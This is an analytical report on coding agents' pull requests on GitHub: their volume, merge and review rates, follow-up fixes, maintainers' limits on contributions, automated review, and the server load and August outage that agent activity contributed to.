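| Claude Code | 1.6 million | 76% |
| Codex | 334,000 | 16% |
| Cursor | 128,000 | 6% |
| Jules | 27,000 | 1.3% |
| Copilot's agent | 13,000 | 0.6% |
| Devin | 8,700 | 0.4% |

Claude Code has more than 120 times as many pull requests as Copilot's agent. Some of that difference comes from how Amplifying counts them. It counts Copilot's agent only when the agent works through its own bot, so it leaves out a fix that a programmer makes with Copilot in her editor and pushes herself. Claude Code's signature identifies its work even when a person opens the pull request. Amplifying warns that agents that sign everything look much bigger than those that rarely do. Its numbers for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are also estimates, which can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements, while its numbers for the other three agents are exact.

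Copilot's agent may also do more of its work in private repositories. Its pull requests fall by 22% on weekends, which suggests that people use it mainly in their jobs, and companies usually keep their code private. Claude Code's pull requests rise by 0.9% on weekends. For all six agents together, the weekend decline is only 2.3%, which suggests that coding agents are not mostly a workday tool, at least in public repositories, although Amplifying concludes that they are. Hobby projects and automations that run every day could both explain why the decline is so small.

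A claim that one agent leads the others is of little use without the date and the method, because a different method can put a different agent first. Khosravani and Mockus found 1.13 million commits by Copilot's agent and 850,000 by Claude Code in their data up to the fall of 2025, but almost none by Codex. They compared their results with AIDev, a collection of more than 900,000 agent pull requests, in which Codex came first and Claude Code barely appeared.

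Even a large error wouldn't bring Copilot's agent near the top of Amplifying's list, though. If its true number were ten times the number listed, it would tie with Cursor. The order could be quite different in private repositories, but only GitHub has those numbers.

### Why the number rose

GitHub noted that activity picked up around June. According to EconoTimes, GitHub gave three reasons: models improved, agent tools and workflows expanded, and more agents ran in the cloud. It didn't say which mattered most.

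All three are plausible, and they reinforce one another. A programmer who runs an agent on her laptop usually handles a few tasks at a time. In the cloud she can start ten and close the laptop, but this only makes sense if the model can finish most of them without her. Automations also remove the need for her to start each agent herself.

However, the number of pull requests opened by agents was already growing very fast before June. According to Claw Times, agents opened about 4 million in September 2025 and more than 17 million the following March, an average increase of about 27% a month. From March to September 2026, the average was about 35%, but the totals for those two months alone don't show when growth sped up. Fedorov dated a sharp acceleration in agent-driven work to mid-December 2025, so June's models can't be the whole explanation.

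To separate the causes, GitHub could publish monthly counts of pull requests started by cloud agents, agents on programmers' computers and automations. If better models were the main reason, all three counts should have risen after a major model release. If the main reason was the move to the cloud, the count for cloud agents should have grown much faster than the count for agents on programmers' computers.

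### Eight times as many commits

Octoverse also reports that, among repositories created during the year, those with an *agent configuration file* had on average eight times as many commits as those without one. This file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sets up or directs a coding agent. It might contain instructions for running the shop's tests, or a note that the mobile app has its own copy of the shipping rule. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October and analyzed the instructions in 5,998 of them, about 26%.

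GitHub cautions that the eightfold difference is a correlation. Many new repositories are homework, experiments or projects that their owners abandoned after a day, and few people write agent instructions for these. Suppose every serious project has 100 commits and every abandoned one has 2, whether or not anyone uses an agent. If 94% of the repositories with a configuration file are serious and 10% of those without one are, the averages are about 94 and 12 commits, an eightfold difference even though agents added no commits.

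Robbes and colleagues' data fit this explanation and the other one equally well. Of the new projects with the fewest commits, 49% had agent files, compared with 69% of those with the most, but that could also be because agents make a project grow faster and so move it into the busier group.

Agents can also raise the number of commits without doing more work. A programmer might save the shipping fix and its test in one commit. Replit's agent saves a checkpoint after every prompt, so three prompts for the same fix would leave three commits.

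The comparison is also separate from the 40%. Agents don't need a configuration file, although Rojas describes it as the start of the process behind their pull requests. Robbes and colleagues found commits by agents in 30% of the new projects where they found no agent files. Those projects are in the group "without a file" despite using agents, so the eightfold difference isn't between projects that use agents and projects that don't.

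A better test would follow the same repositories before and after they added the file, and compare them with similar repositories that never added it. It should also count something other than commits, such as bugs fixed or features released.

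## What happens to a pull request that an agent started

Agents now start more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub. Studies of agents from the first half of 2025 found that projects merged most of the agents' pull requests, though the rate varied widely between agents. The merged changes needed corrections more often than changes made by people.

### From the first push to a decision

Once Copilot's cloud agent has finished its fix for the web shop's shipping bug and the tests have run, the programmer can ask for a correction, merge the pull request or close it. If she forgets about it, it stays open until somebody closes it.

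*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes several studies of why agents' pull requests fail. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of rejected pull requests and found that in most cases reviewers had abandoned them, someone had already submitted the same change, or the build or tests had failed. Watanabe and colleagues found that when Claude Code's pull requests needed revision, the main reasons were bugs, documentation and the project's own standards.

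A rejection is weak evidence of bad code. If two programmers each assign an agent to fix the same shipping bug, the owner will merge one fix and close the other, even if it is also good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

### Merge rate, review time and reversal

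The *merge rate* is the share of pull requests that projects accept, and it depends on whether researchers count those still open. If an agent opens 100 pull requests and the owners merge 60, close 20 without merging them and leave 20 open, the merge rate is 60% with the open ones included and 75% without them.

*Review time* is usually the time from when a pull request is ready until its first review or its merge. It measures waiting rather than effort, so a change that sits over a weekend has a review time of 60 hours even if someone reads it in five minutes.

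A *reversal*, or revert, is a commit that undoes a merged change. Some researchers also count follow-up fixes, which correct a change without removing it.

If the agent corrects the shipping rule on the website but misses the copy in the mobile app, customers who order through the app still pay for shipping. Yet the pull request looks perfect on all three measures: the tests pass, a colleague approves the change in ten minutes, and nobody reverts it, because the website fix is right.

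### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Most of the research uses AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests from 2025. Its curated part has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares these with 4,027 pull requests by people in 810 of the same projects. More recent rates come from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which covers public projects of any size and leaves out pull requests too new to have a decision.

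| | Popular projects, December 2024 to July 2025 (Kraishan's counts) | Public projects of any size, late 2026 (Amplifying) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% of 21,799 | 85% |
| People | 76% of 4,027 | No figure |
| Cursor | 65% of 1,541 | No figure |
| Claude Code | 59% of 459 | 91% |
| Devin | 54% of 4,827 | No figure |
| Copilot's agent | 43% of 4,970 | 68% |

In the older data, projects merged 71% of all agents' pull requests, but Codex opened almost two-thirds of them. Without Codex the rate falls to 51%.

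Codex and Copilot differ partly in when they open a pull request. Copilot's cloud agent opens a draft before it has finished, so its failed attempts count as unmerged pull requests. A Codex user can look at the result first and open a pull request only if she likes it, so many of its failures never reach GitHub.

The agents also got different work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) identifies 8,106 bug fixes in the same curated set, which make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests but only 20% of Codex's. Fixes seem hard to get accepted. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which projects rejected 46% of agents' proposed fixes. Agents do better on simple, low-risk work such as documentation, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the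 Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that projects merge agents' security-related changes less often and take longer to review them.

Claude Code's merge rate probably rose from 59% to 91% both because the models improved and because the mix of projects changed. In a small personal project, the person who started the agent often merges its work herself. LogicStar, whose dashboard tracks agents' pull requests, finds that agents' merge rates drop significantly in more popular projects, while people's rates stay more stable.

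The fairest comparison is between pull requests by the same person in the same project. Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code, and Farrag reports that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than others by the same people. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) examined 64 features of 40,214 pull requests in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on merging, whether or not an agent was used. A trusted maintainer who uses an agent may well have a better chance of a merge than an unknown contributor who writes all the code by hand.

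### How much review they get

Duma and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests, as cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Amplifying found a human reviewer for 44% of the 268 merged pull requests it examined in projects that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars.

These counts vary widely between samples. Amplifying's page on *GitHub Copilot* reports that 64.2% of the agent's merged pull requests in a sample of 120 had a human review, but that only 4.2% in a broader count had any review record, even from a bot. The two figures can't both describe the agent's usual work.

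Someone may also have read a change even if the pull request has no record of a review. Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that programmers increasingly review code in their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request.

Studies of how quickly pull requests are reviewed and merged seem to conflict. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects. Those made with an agent's help took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for the rest, although they changed more code. Faros AI, which sells data on programmers' work, reported the opposite trend among 22,000 developers. As their organizations went from their lowest to their highest use of AI, the median time in review grew more than fivefold, according to Treude and Baltes. Merges without any review also rose by 31%.

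The kind of project could explain the difference. The typical Java project had three stars and three authors, so there was often no reviewer to wait for. In a large company, some changes wait in a longer review queue and others skip the queue.

When people do review, they sometimes draw on knowledge of code the agent didn't touch, as a colleague would by warning that the mobile app has its own shipping rule. Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change. At least 6.5% of the comments contained one, and the method misses many. Such comments were more common in larger projects, but the increase was about the same for people's pull requests, so there is little sign that agents need this help more than people do.

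### Defects, corrections and reversals

Kraishan searched the new lines in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear. Per line of code, the differences were negligible. A pattern search doesn't show whether an attacker could use a flaw, and it misses flaws that depend on context, such as a customer page that opens without a login.

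The evidence on later corrections is harder to read, because the agent with the fewest reversals has the most follow-up fixes.

| | Reversed within 90 days (Kraishan) | Fixed within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot's agent | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

People's changes had a reversal rate of 11.5%, much higher than Codex's, but the two rates may not be comparable. Kraishan counts any commit whose message looks like a reversal and that touches the pull request's most-changed file. In a busy file, that commit may undo somebody else's work. The two groups also come from partly different projects, since at least 45% of the Codex changes come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample.

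Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the stronger design. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a bug in at least one of the same files, then used human annotators and an AI judge to decide whether each later pull request corrected the original change. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

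That is about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges. The same agent opened 70% of the fixes, so people may be merging agents' work early and having the agent correct it afterwards. This is reasonable if mistakes are easy to fix, but a bad idea for code that handles payments.

If someone later added the missing change to the mobile app, neither method would catch the original omission, because the fix would touch a different file. The data are also old for this field, ending in July 2025, when Claude Code had opened 459 of the pull requests in the curated set. By October 2026 it was opening about 1.6 million a week in public projects, with much stronger models.

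### What Octoverse adds

Agent-started pull requests change several files more often than others (87% against 79%), and Rojas notes that this can give reviewers more to check. At September's volume, that 87% is about 96 million pull requests a month.

The number of files is a rough guide to difficulty. The shipping fix and its test touch two files, while renaming a function can touch 40 and take a minute to review. Still, GitHub's count suggests a change since 2025. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used 2025 data to compare 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues summarize its finding as agents making smaller and more localized changes. Agents may now get larger jobs, or the private projects in GitHub's count may differ from the public ones in AIDev.

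Octoverse also counts 1.3 billion merged pull requests, but that figure doesn't give a merge rate for agents. It covers everyone on GitHub over a full year, and neither Rojas nor EconoTimes reports how many of those pull requests agents started. They also don't report the total number of pull requests opened that year, so even the overall merge rate is unknown.

A monthly total of merged pull requests wouldn't show what share of the agents' pull requests were merged. Suppose GitHub had 270 million new pull requests in September, including the 110 million from agents, and owners merged 190 million. (The 270 and 190 million are invented.) The agents' merge rate could be anywhere from 27%, if owners merged all 160 million of the others, to 100%. To find the actual rate, GitHub would have to track what happened to the agent-started pull requests.

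### The maintainers' complaint

An agent can write a change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and needs 20 minutes per pull request, so she can review 15. If 15 arrive and 10 are good, she merges 10. If agents help outsiders submit 45, of which 15 are good, she still gets through only 15 and finds about 5 good ones. The project received more good work and merged half as much of it. (These numbers are invented too.)

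Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 policies, essays, product announcements and other documents about pull requests and agents, and 35 described a shortage of review capacity as a problem. Companies with products to sell wrote 22 of the 50, so the count doesn't show how common the shortage is. The nine documents by maintainers all dealt with what projects may expect of contributors, and none described the volume of pull requests as a problem. Ghostty's maintainers wrote that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions. Writing a patch used to take long enough to deter people who didn't care much about the project.

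| Project | Policy |
|---|---|
| Ghostty, a terminal program | Automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Takes code only from its maintainers |
| OpenAI's Codex | Takes no code from outsiders |
| Rust, a programming language | Allows AI-generated changes only with disclosure and prior arrangement, and only for noncritical code |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Bans agents that act without a person's approval |
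| Linux, an operating system kernel | Asks contributors to label changes made with AI tools |

OpenAI justified its rule on the unusual grounds that writing the code "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". If the maintainers can have an agent write a fix, finished code from an outside contributor saves them little work, though a good description of the bug still helps.

Most projects with a policy don't go this far. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examines 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects. In an earlier study of 118 policies, the same researchers found that most were positive toward AI.

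### Useful fixes and limits on pull requests

The reply to the maintainers is that agents also write fixes nobody would otherwise have written. Most projects have outdated instructions, missing tests and small bugs that nobody gets around to fixing. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes agents with narrow tasks that GitHub used to tidy up code. People reviewed every proposal and merged 79%. But GitHub chose the agents and their tasks, so this result doesn't show that maintainers would welcome the same changes from strangers.

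GitHub has responded by letting projects limit the pull requests they receive. In February, GitHub (2026) let owners turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators. In June, GitHub (2026) added a milder measure, a limit on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, an organization has been able to set one limit for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

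Small projects use the limits too. In a mailing list discussion among the maintainers of GRASS GIS, a free mapping program, Choinière (2026, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*) explained that the list of exempt people was empty for now so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of Homebrew, AutoGPT and OpenClaw praising the limits. Homebrew's Mike McQuaid writes that enthusiastic users had long submitted many nearly identical pull requests, and that AI made this worse. GitHub chose these testimonials and gives no figures on whether the limits improved the quality of submissions.

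Pull requests from a user's agents count toward the limit, but drafts don't. The limit doesn't stop one person from sending a single poor change to each of 500 projects. GitHub is exploring controls for that case.

Newcomers have traditionally earned a reputation by contributing, and Treude and Baltes warn that limits and bans take away some of that opportunity. They found only two documents that propose a way for outsiders to contribute without pull requests. In both proposals, an outsider submits a prompt instead of code. Neither document describes a project that does this.

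### Copilot code review

Copilot can review a pull request and comment on the lines that may need attention. Until recently, somebody had to choose a Lite, Balanced or Max effort level for the review. In the November 17 update, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduces Adaptive, which chooses the level based on each pull request's complexity and risk. Balanced remains the default. Adaptive could mistake a one-character change to a shipping rule for a routine one. Fusion has the same difficulty with tasks that look easy.

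Copilot can now also read related repositories to find code that depends on a change. If the mobile app were in a separate repository, this would be the right tool for finding its copy of the rule, but for now it works only with public repositories, and a shop's code is usually private. Another new feature looks for passwords and access keys. It checks for more than 500 known formats and uses AI models to find those with no fixed format. All three features are still in preview.

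Copilot increasingly reviews other agents' work. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a project requires before a merge. This setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The shop could allow it for documentation and require a person to approve anything that affects prices.

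Automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted agents, according to He and colleagues, cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

### When agents review agents

A review by Copilot is useful when nobody would otherwise have read the change, because it may catch an exposed password or a failing case with little effort. Something is lost, though, when it replaces a review by a person.

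A team that leaves reviews to agents can lose knowledge of the project. According to Farrag, Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft in 2013 that reviews also spread knowledge within a team and produce alternative solutions. The shop's colleague may have learned about the app's shipping rule by reviewing an earlier change. If agents did all the reviews for two years, nobody left on the team might know the rule.

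An agent reviewer may also lack independence, because it can share the author's blind spots, as with the critic inside Fusion. It tends to judge only the change it was given, while a colleague might ask whether the shop should have the rule in two places.

Agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code, according to an analysis by Treude that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite. A programmer who relies on Copilot's approval is still responsible for a change she may never have read.

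The usual measures of review are also less informative when agents review other agents' work. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) describes how Copilot comments on a change, the cloud agent revises it, and Copilot marks its own comment as resolved. A new page in each repository shows how people act on Copilot's feedback. A project where agents did everything could score very well on that page even if most of the comments were trivial.

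### Completed work or more code

Octoverse's totals count activity, so they can't show whether GitHub meets Parikh's standard, which is completed work rather than more code. Merged pull requests come closest to measuring completed work, but a merged pull request can be a mistake, a partial fix or one of three attempts to fix the same bug.

GitHub gives its business customers somewhat better data. Since September, their reports have shown how long pull requests wait for a first review, how long the reviews take, and how long approved changes wait for a merge. But according to GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026), these times cover only pull requests that one person opened and another reviewed, so a company can't use them to see whether its reviewers are falling behind on work from Copilot's cloud agent. Each entry has a field for who opened the pull requests,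 which would make it easy for GitHub to add agents later, though the only value so far is "human".

To test Parikh's standard, GitHub could publish how many of the pull requests that agents started in one month the owners merged, and how many of those someone corrected or reversed within 90 days. It could report the same for pull requests with no detected agent in the same projects. GitHub already has the records, but they wouldn't show whether a change solved the customer's problem, so the shop would also have to check whether complaints about shipping charges stopped.

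## How agent activity strains GitHub's servers

Agents' pull requests add to the load on GitHub's servers as well as to reviewers' work. GitHub added four million processor cores during 2026 to keep up with activity, which reached 7.38 billion commits in September. It still had an outage of more than seven hours in August.

### Why agents load a code host differently

A programmer usually commits when she has finished something. But an agent may commit after almost every step, as Brian Celenza, a GitHub engineer, explained in a post quoted in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026). Agents in the cloud also have good reason to push each commit right away, because the temporary computers they run on disappear afterwards.

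Agents need more copies of a project, too. A programmer downloads the repository once and then fetches only what has changed. If she starts ten cloud sessions, each one downloads its own copy. (Ten sessions in worktrees on her laptop would share one history and add almost no downloads.)

Each push can start automated tests on fresh machines that download the project again. Automated systems fetch busy repositories more than a thousand times a minute, according to 新智元's *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026), a Chinese news article. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a mirror of its GitHub repositories to supply code for its tests. The mirror handles more than 100 million requests a week.

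### One fix, from download to merge

Suppose the web shop's programmer assigns the shipping bug to Copilot's cloud agent. The shop has turned off the rule that makes Copilot's checks wait for approval, so every push starts three jobs: the tests, the build and a security scan. The project is a 100-megabyte download, and the agent pushes six times. (These numbers are invented.)

GitHub Actions starts a temporary computer that downloads the repository and occupies processor cores and memory for the whole session. Git stores a project's history in compressed files called packfiles. Cursor's *git at any scale* describes these files as convenient on a programmer's own machine but awkward to manage on a server.

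Each push sends only a few kilobytes. GitHub checks that the new commits connect to the existing history, scans them for passwords, saves them in five copies of the repository and moves the branch to the newest commit. Then the three jobs start, each on its own computer with its own download.

| | A programmer who pushes once | An agent that pushes six times |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the project | 3 | 19 |
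| Data sent | 0.3 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Automated jobs | 3 | 18 |
| Updates to stored copies | 5 | 30 |

The shop gets the same fix either way, but the agent causes about six times the load. Nearly all of the load is computing and network traffic, since even five copies of the new code take up very little space.

Opening the pull request involves many more systems. In April, GitHub listed twelve that a single pull request can touch, including search, notifications, permissions and databases.

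According to GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017), each push to a project's main branch, including a merge, also makes GitHub test whether every open pull request still merges cleanly. If GitHub still works this way, merging ten open pull requests one after another takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 tests, and merging 100 takes 4,950, about 110 times as many.

### What the commit count measures

Commits reach GitHub only when someone pushes them, so their number is a rough guide to the load. In an online discussion that 新智元 quotes, one programmer objected to the figure for this reason. Another replied that a push with 100 commits takes more work than a push with one. That is true, but pushes and automated jobs are still the better measure, and Smith gives GitHub's figures for both:

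| Per month | A year earlier | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Under 1.5 billion | 7.38 billion (September) | More than 5 times |
| Pushes | 0.69 billion | 3.35 billion | 4.9 times |
| GitHub Actions runs | About 0.8 billion | 3.26 billion (September) | 4 times |
| All Git activity | 218.2 billion events | 473.3 billion events (August) | 2.2 times |

There are about 140 Git events for every push, so most of the activity must still be reading. But pushes grew more than twice as fast as overall activity, and they are the operation GitHub's storage system handles worst.

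Press accounts differ on how much commits grew. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports a sixfold increase, while Smith and 新智元, both drawing on GitHub's engineering posts, give "more than five times". Both could be right if the true figure is at least 5.5 and Tom's Hardware rounded up, but the lower figure is safer.

September's total of 7.38 billion commits also doesn't fit with a figure from August. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov wrote that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Such a large increase in about a month would be extraordinary, so GitHub probably changed how it counts. If commits had risen steadily to Fedorov's figures, the twelve months to September would have totaled at most 28.8 billion, well short of the 34.3 billion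 in Octoverse.

### Four million cores

GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025. By February 2026, it was designing for thirty times its scale at that point. GitHub said the main driver was a change in how people build software, with agents doing more of the work.

By August GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of storage. By October 28 the year's additions had reached 4 million cores, 160 petabytes and 50 terabits per second of network capacity, Tom's Hardware reported. The added network capacity could send the shop's 100-megabyte project about 62,000 times a second. The published totals don't show how much of the hardware runs automated jobs and how much stores code, but the jobs clearly need a lot of it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that Actions had used 2.1 billion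 minutes of computing in one unfinished week in April, up from 1 billion a week in 2025.

Electricity, as well as money, limited how much capacity GitHub could add. GitHub installed as much hardware in its own data centers as the power supply allowed, and sped up its move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's share of GitHub's load rose from 12% in May to about 58% in August.

### The outage of August 17

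At 13:40 UTC on August 17, a new peak in traffic overwhelmed part of a data center in the central United States. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) traced the failure to a program that carries traffic between services. The program reached its limit on simultaneous requests, and GitHub's automatic scaling didn't add capacity. Requests piled up at the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, and slowed the system that checks users' identities. Most of GitHub depends on that system, so the failure spread to the website, pull requests, issues, Actions and Copilot. At one point more than half of incoming requests failed, according to a GitHub chart that 新智元 reproduces.

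The availability report gives the incident's length as 7 hours and 35 minutes, and Fedorov's post gives 7 hours and 47 minutes. Most services recovered much sooner. The newsletter Main Branch puts the broad recovery at 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the start. Copilot's login service did not recover until 21:02 because a bug in VS Code made the editor send more requests each time one failed. This raised traffic from at most 9,000 requests a second to as many as 100,000.

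Agents that depend on GitHub stopped working too. Cursor reported disruptions to its automations and cloud agents for 6 hours and 6 minutes.

It isn't certain that agents caused the peak. Fedorov blamed a lack of capacity and linked the pressure to the growth in commits, but he didn't mention agents. They probably contributed, given GitHub's explanation in April of why its traffic was growing, but GitHub hasn't published what share of that day's traffic came from agents. The outage began at 9:40 a.m. New York time on a Monday, when many people start work and many of them start agents.

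Other failures that month are better evidence that automation strains the servers. GitHub listed five incidents:

| Start | Length | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 6 | 10 h 42 min | Actions | A routine update briefly reduced capacity when little was spare |
| August 17 | 7 h 35 min | Most of GitHub | A traffic peak that one data center couldn't handle |
| August 20 | 9 h 54 min | Status updates for some cloud agent tasks | An outage at a database provider |
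| August 26 | 2 h 50 min | Actions | A burst of events overloaded a database |
| August 27 | 2 h 8 min | The Kimi K3 model in Copilot | A fault at the model's provider |

GitHub acknowledged after the August 26 failure that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions. People's pushes also start automated jobs, so this doesn't prove that agents were responsible.

### What is slow in the present design

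GitHub's storage system, Spokes, keeps five full copies of each repository by default. GitHub (2021) described them as spread over three data centers. Keeping several copies protects the code if a server fails and lets several servers handle reads. But every copy takes part in every push, so a push is only as fast as the slowest copy. If GitHub adds copies to serve more readers, pushes get slower.

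A push also locks the whole repository so that two changes can't conflict, and other pushes have to wait. The wait is longer when GitHub splits a repository's copies between its own data center and Azure, because the two are about 1,600 kilometers apart, a message takes 25 milliseconds to get there and back, and each push needs several such exchanges, 新智元 reports. With three exchanges, a push takes at least 75 milliseconds, so the repository can accept at most 13 a second. That is plenty for the web shop, but if 2,000 agents each pushed to one repository once a minute, about 33 pushes would arrive every second and the queue would keep growing.

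Large companies had this problem before coding agents. In 2021, GitHub described failed pushes to *monorepos* (repositories that each hold the code for many projects), including its own monorepo. Part of its solution was to help customers combine several pushes into one, whereas agents make many separate pushes.

Slow pushes matter little for most agents, though Smith warns that they can limit how fast an agent works. If a job needs 50 model calls at five seconds each and six pushes at one second each, the pushes take about 2% of the time. Push speed becomes important when many agents wait for the same repository.

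### The new Git architecture

GitHub is replacing this design in stages while the site keeps running. As an interim step, it has copied 99.99999% of its repositories to Azure, according to *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026). GitHub has about a billion repositories, so about 100 have not been copied. These are probably the largest or busiest, for which the extra distance would cause the most trouble.

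GitHub will use *per-reference quorums*. A reference is a name, such as a branch name, that points to a commit, and a quorum is the number of copies that must agree before a change counts. With a separate quorum for each reference, an agent pushing to one branch shouldn't have to wait for an agent pushing to another.

The larger change is to separate storing code from serving it. GitHub will keep the code in Azure Blob Storage, which makes its own backup copies, and handle requests on separate servers. It can then add servers when many people or agents want to read a project, without slowing pushes. Only the last step of a push, updating the reference, will need agreement across the system. Checking the history and scanning for passwords can happen independently, and other machines will clean up old data.

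*Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system in which thousands of agents can push to one repository at once. In GitHub's internal benchmarks, the new system handled up to 35 times as many writes, but that is a best case that GitHub may not achieve with real traffic. The gain should be greatest when agents push to separate branches. Changes to the main branch all update the same reference, so they must still be applied one at a time, though each may take less time.

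GitHub plans to offer the new architecture in 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *「GitHub Universe 2026」開幕、最適モデル自動選択機能「Copilot Fusion」のGAを発表 高速化した新Gitアーキテクチャも来年提供へ* (2026), a Japanese report from the conference. In August, Fedorov promised to gradually roll out the improvements to reading, beginning with the largest monorepos.

OpenAI has already replaced the servers behind its own monorepo for similar reasons. According to Smith's *OpenAI Kept Git and Rebuilt Everything Behind It* (2026), the new system, Pando, moves nearly a petabyte of Git data a day and cut the median push delay by about 80%. OpenAI's job was easier in one respect, because GitHub has to support a billion repositories with very different uses.

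### Reliability or new features

Some customers had wanted GitHub to put reliability first long before the August outage. In February, one wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that they had moved a company to GitHub Enterprise the year before and were now considering leaving because of constant partial outages. They liked Copilot but had chosen GitHub as a place to keep code. In May, The Register's *Git is unprepared for the AI coding tsunami* reported that Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, was leaving GitHub over its outages.

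The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* obtained figures from GitHub showing that load had risen about 3.5 times over two years, and asked why GitHub couldn't handle that growth. Much of the increase came in the final months of that period, though, and GitHub's traffic has grown a great deal since. ITWriting's *GitHub reliability and scalability* attributes the reliability problems to AI and to how much GitHub gives away for free. It also mentions a competing explanation, that GitHub has lost its best engineers under Microsoft.

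GitHub responded in its August report by ranking its priorities as "availability, then capacity, then features." Fedorov wrote that growth did not excuse the outages, admitted that the company's operating practices had not kept up, and said GitHub had moved teams to work on reliability.

The details of the August failures partly support the critics. GitHub had no automatic way to slow incoming jobs when the Actions database was overloaded, and its limits on repeated requests were too loose. Slowing jobs automatically and strictly limiting repeated requests are standard precautions that don't require a new storage system. But moving programmers from Copilot to reliability work wouldn't have supplied more electricity to a full data center. New features like Copilot Projects also add to the load by making it easier to run many agents at once. GitHub still has a financial reason to release them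 because it now charges for Copilot by usage.

Customers who don't want to wait for the new architecture can move some of the load elsewhere. In July, Entire, founded by former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, opened a preview of a service that mirrors code hosted on GitHub. Agents can download code from the mirrors while the original stays on GitHub, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-GitHub chief’s Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (2026). On August 17, a mirror could have kept those downloads going, but teams would still have had to wait to review and merge pull requests on GitHub.
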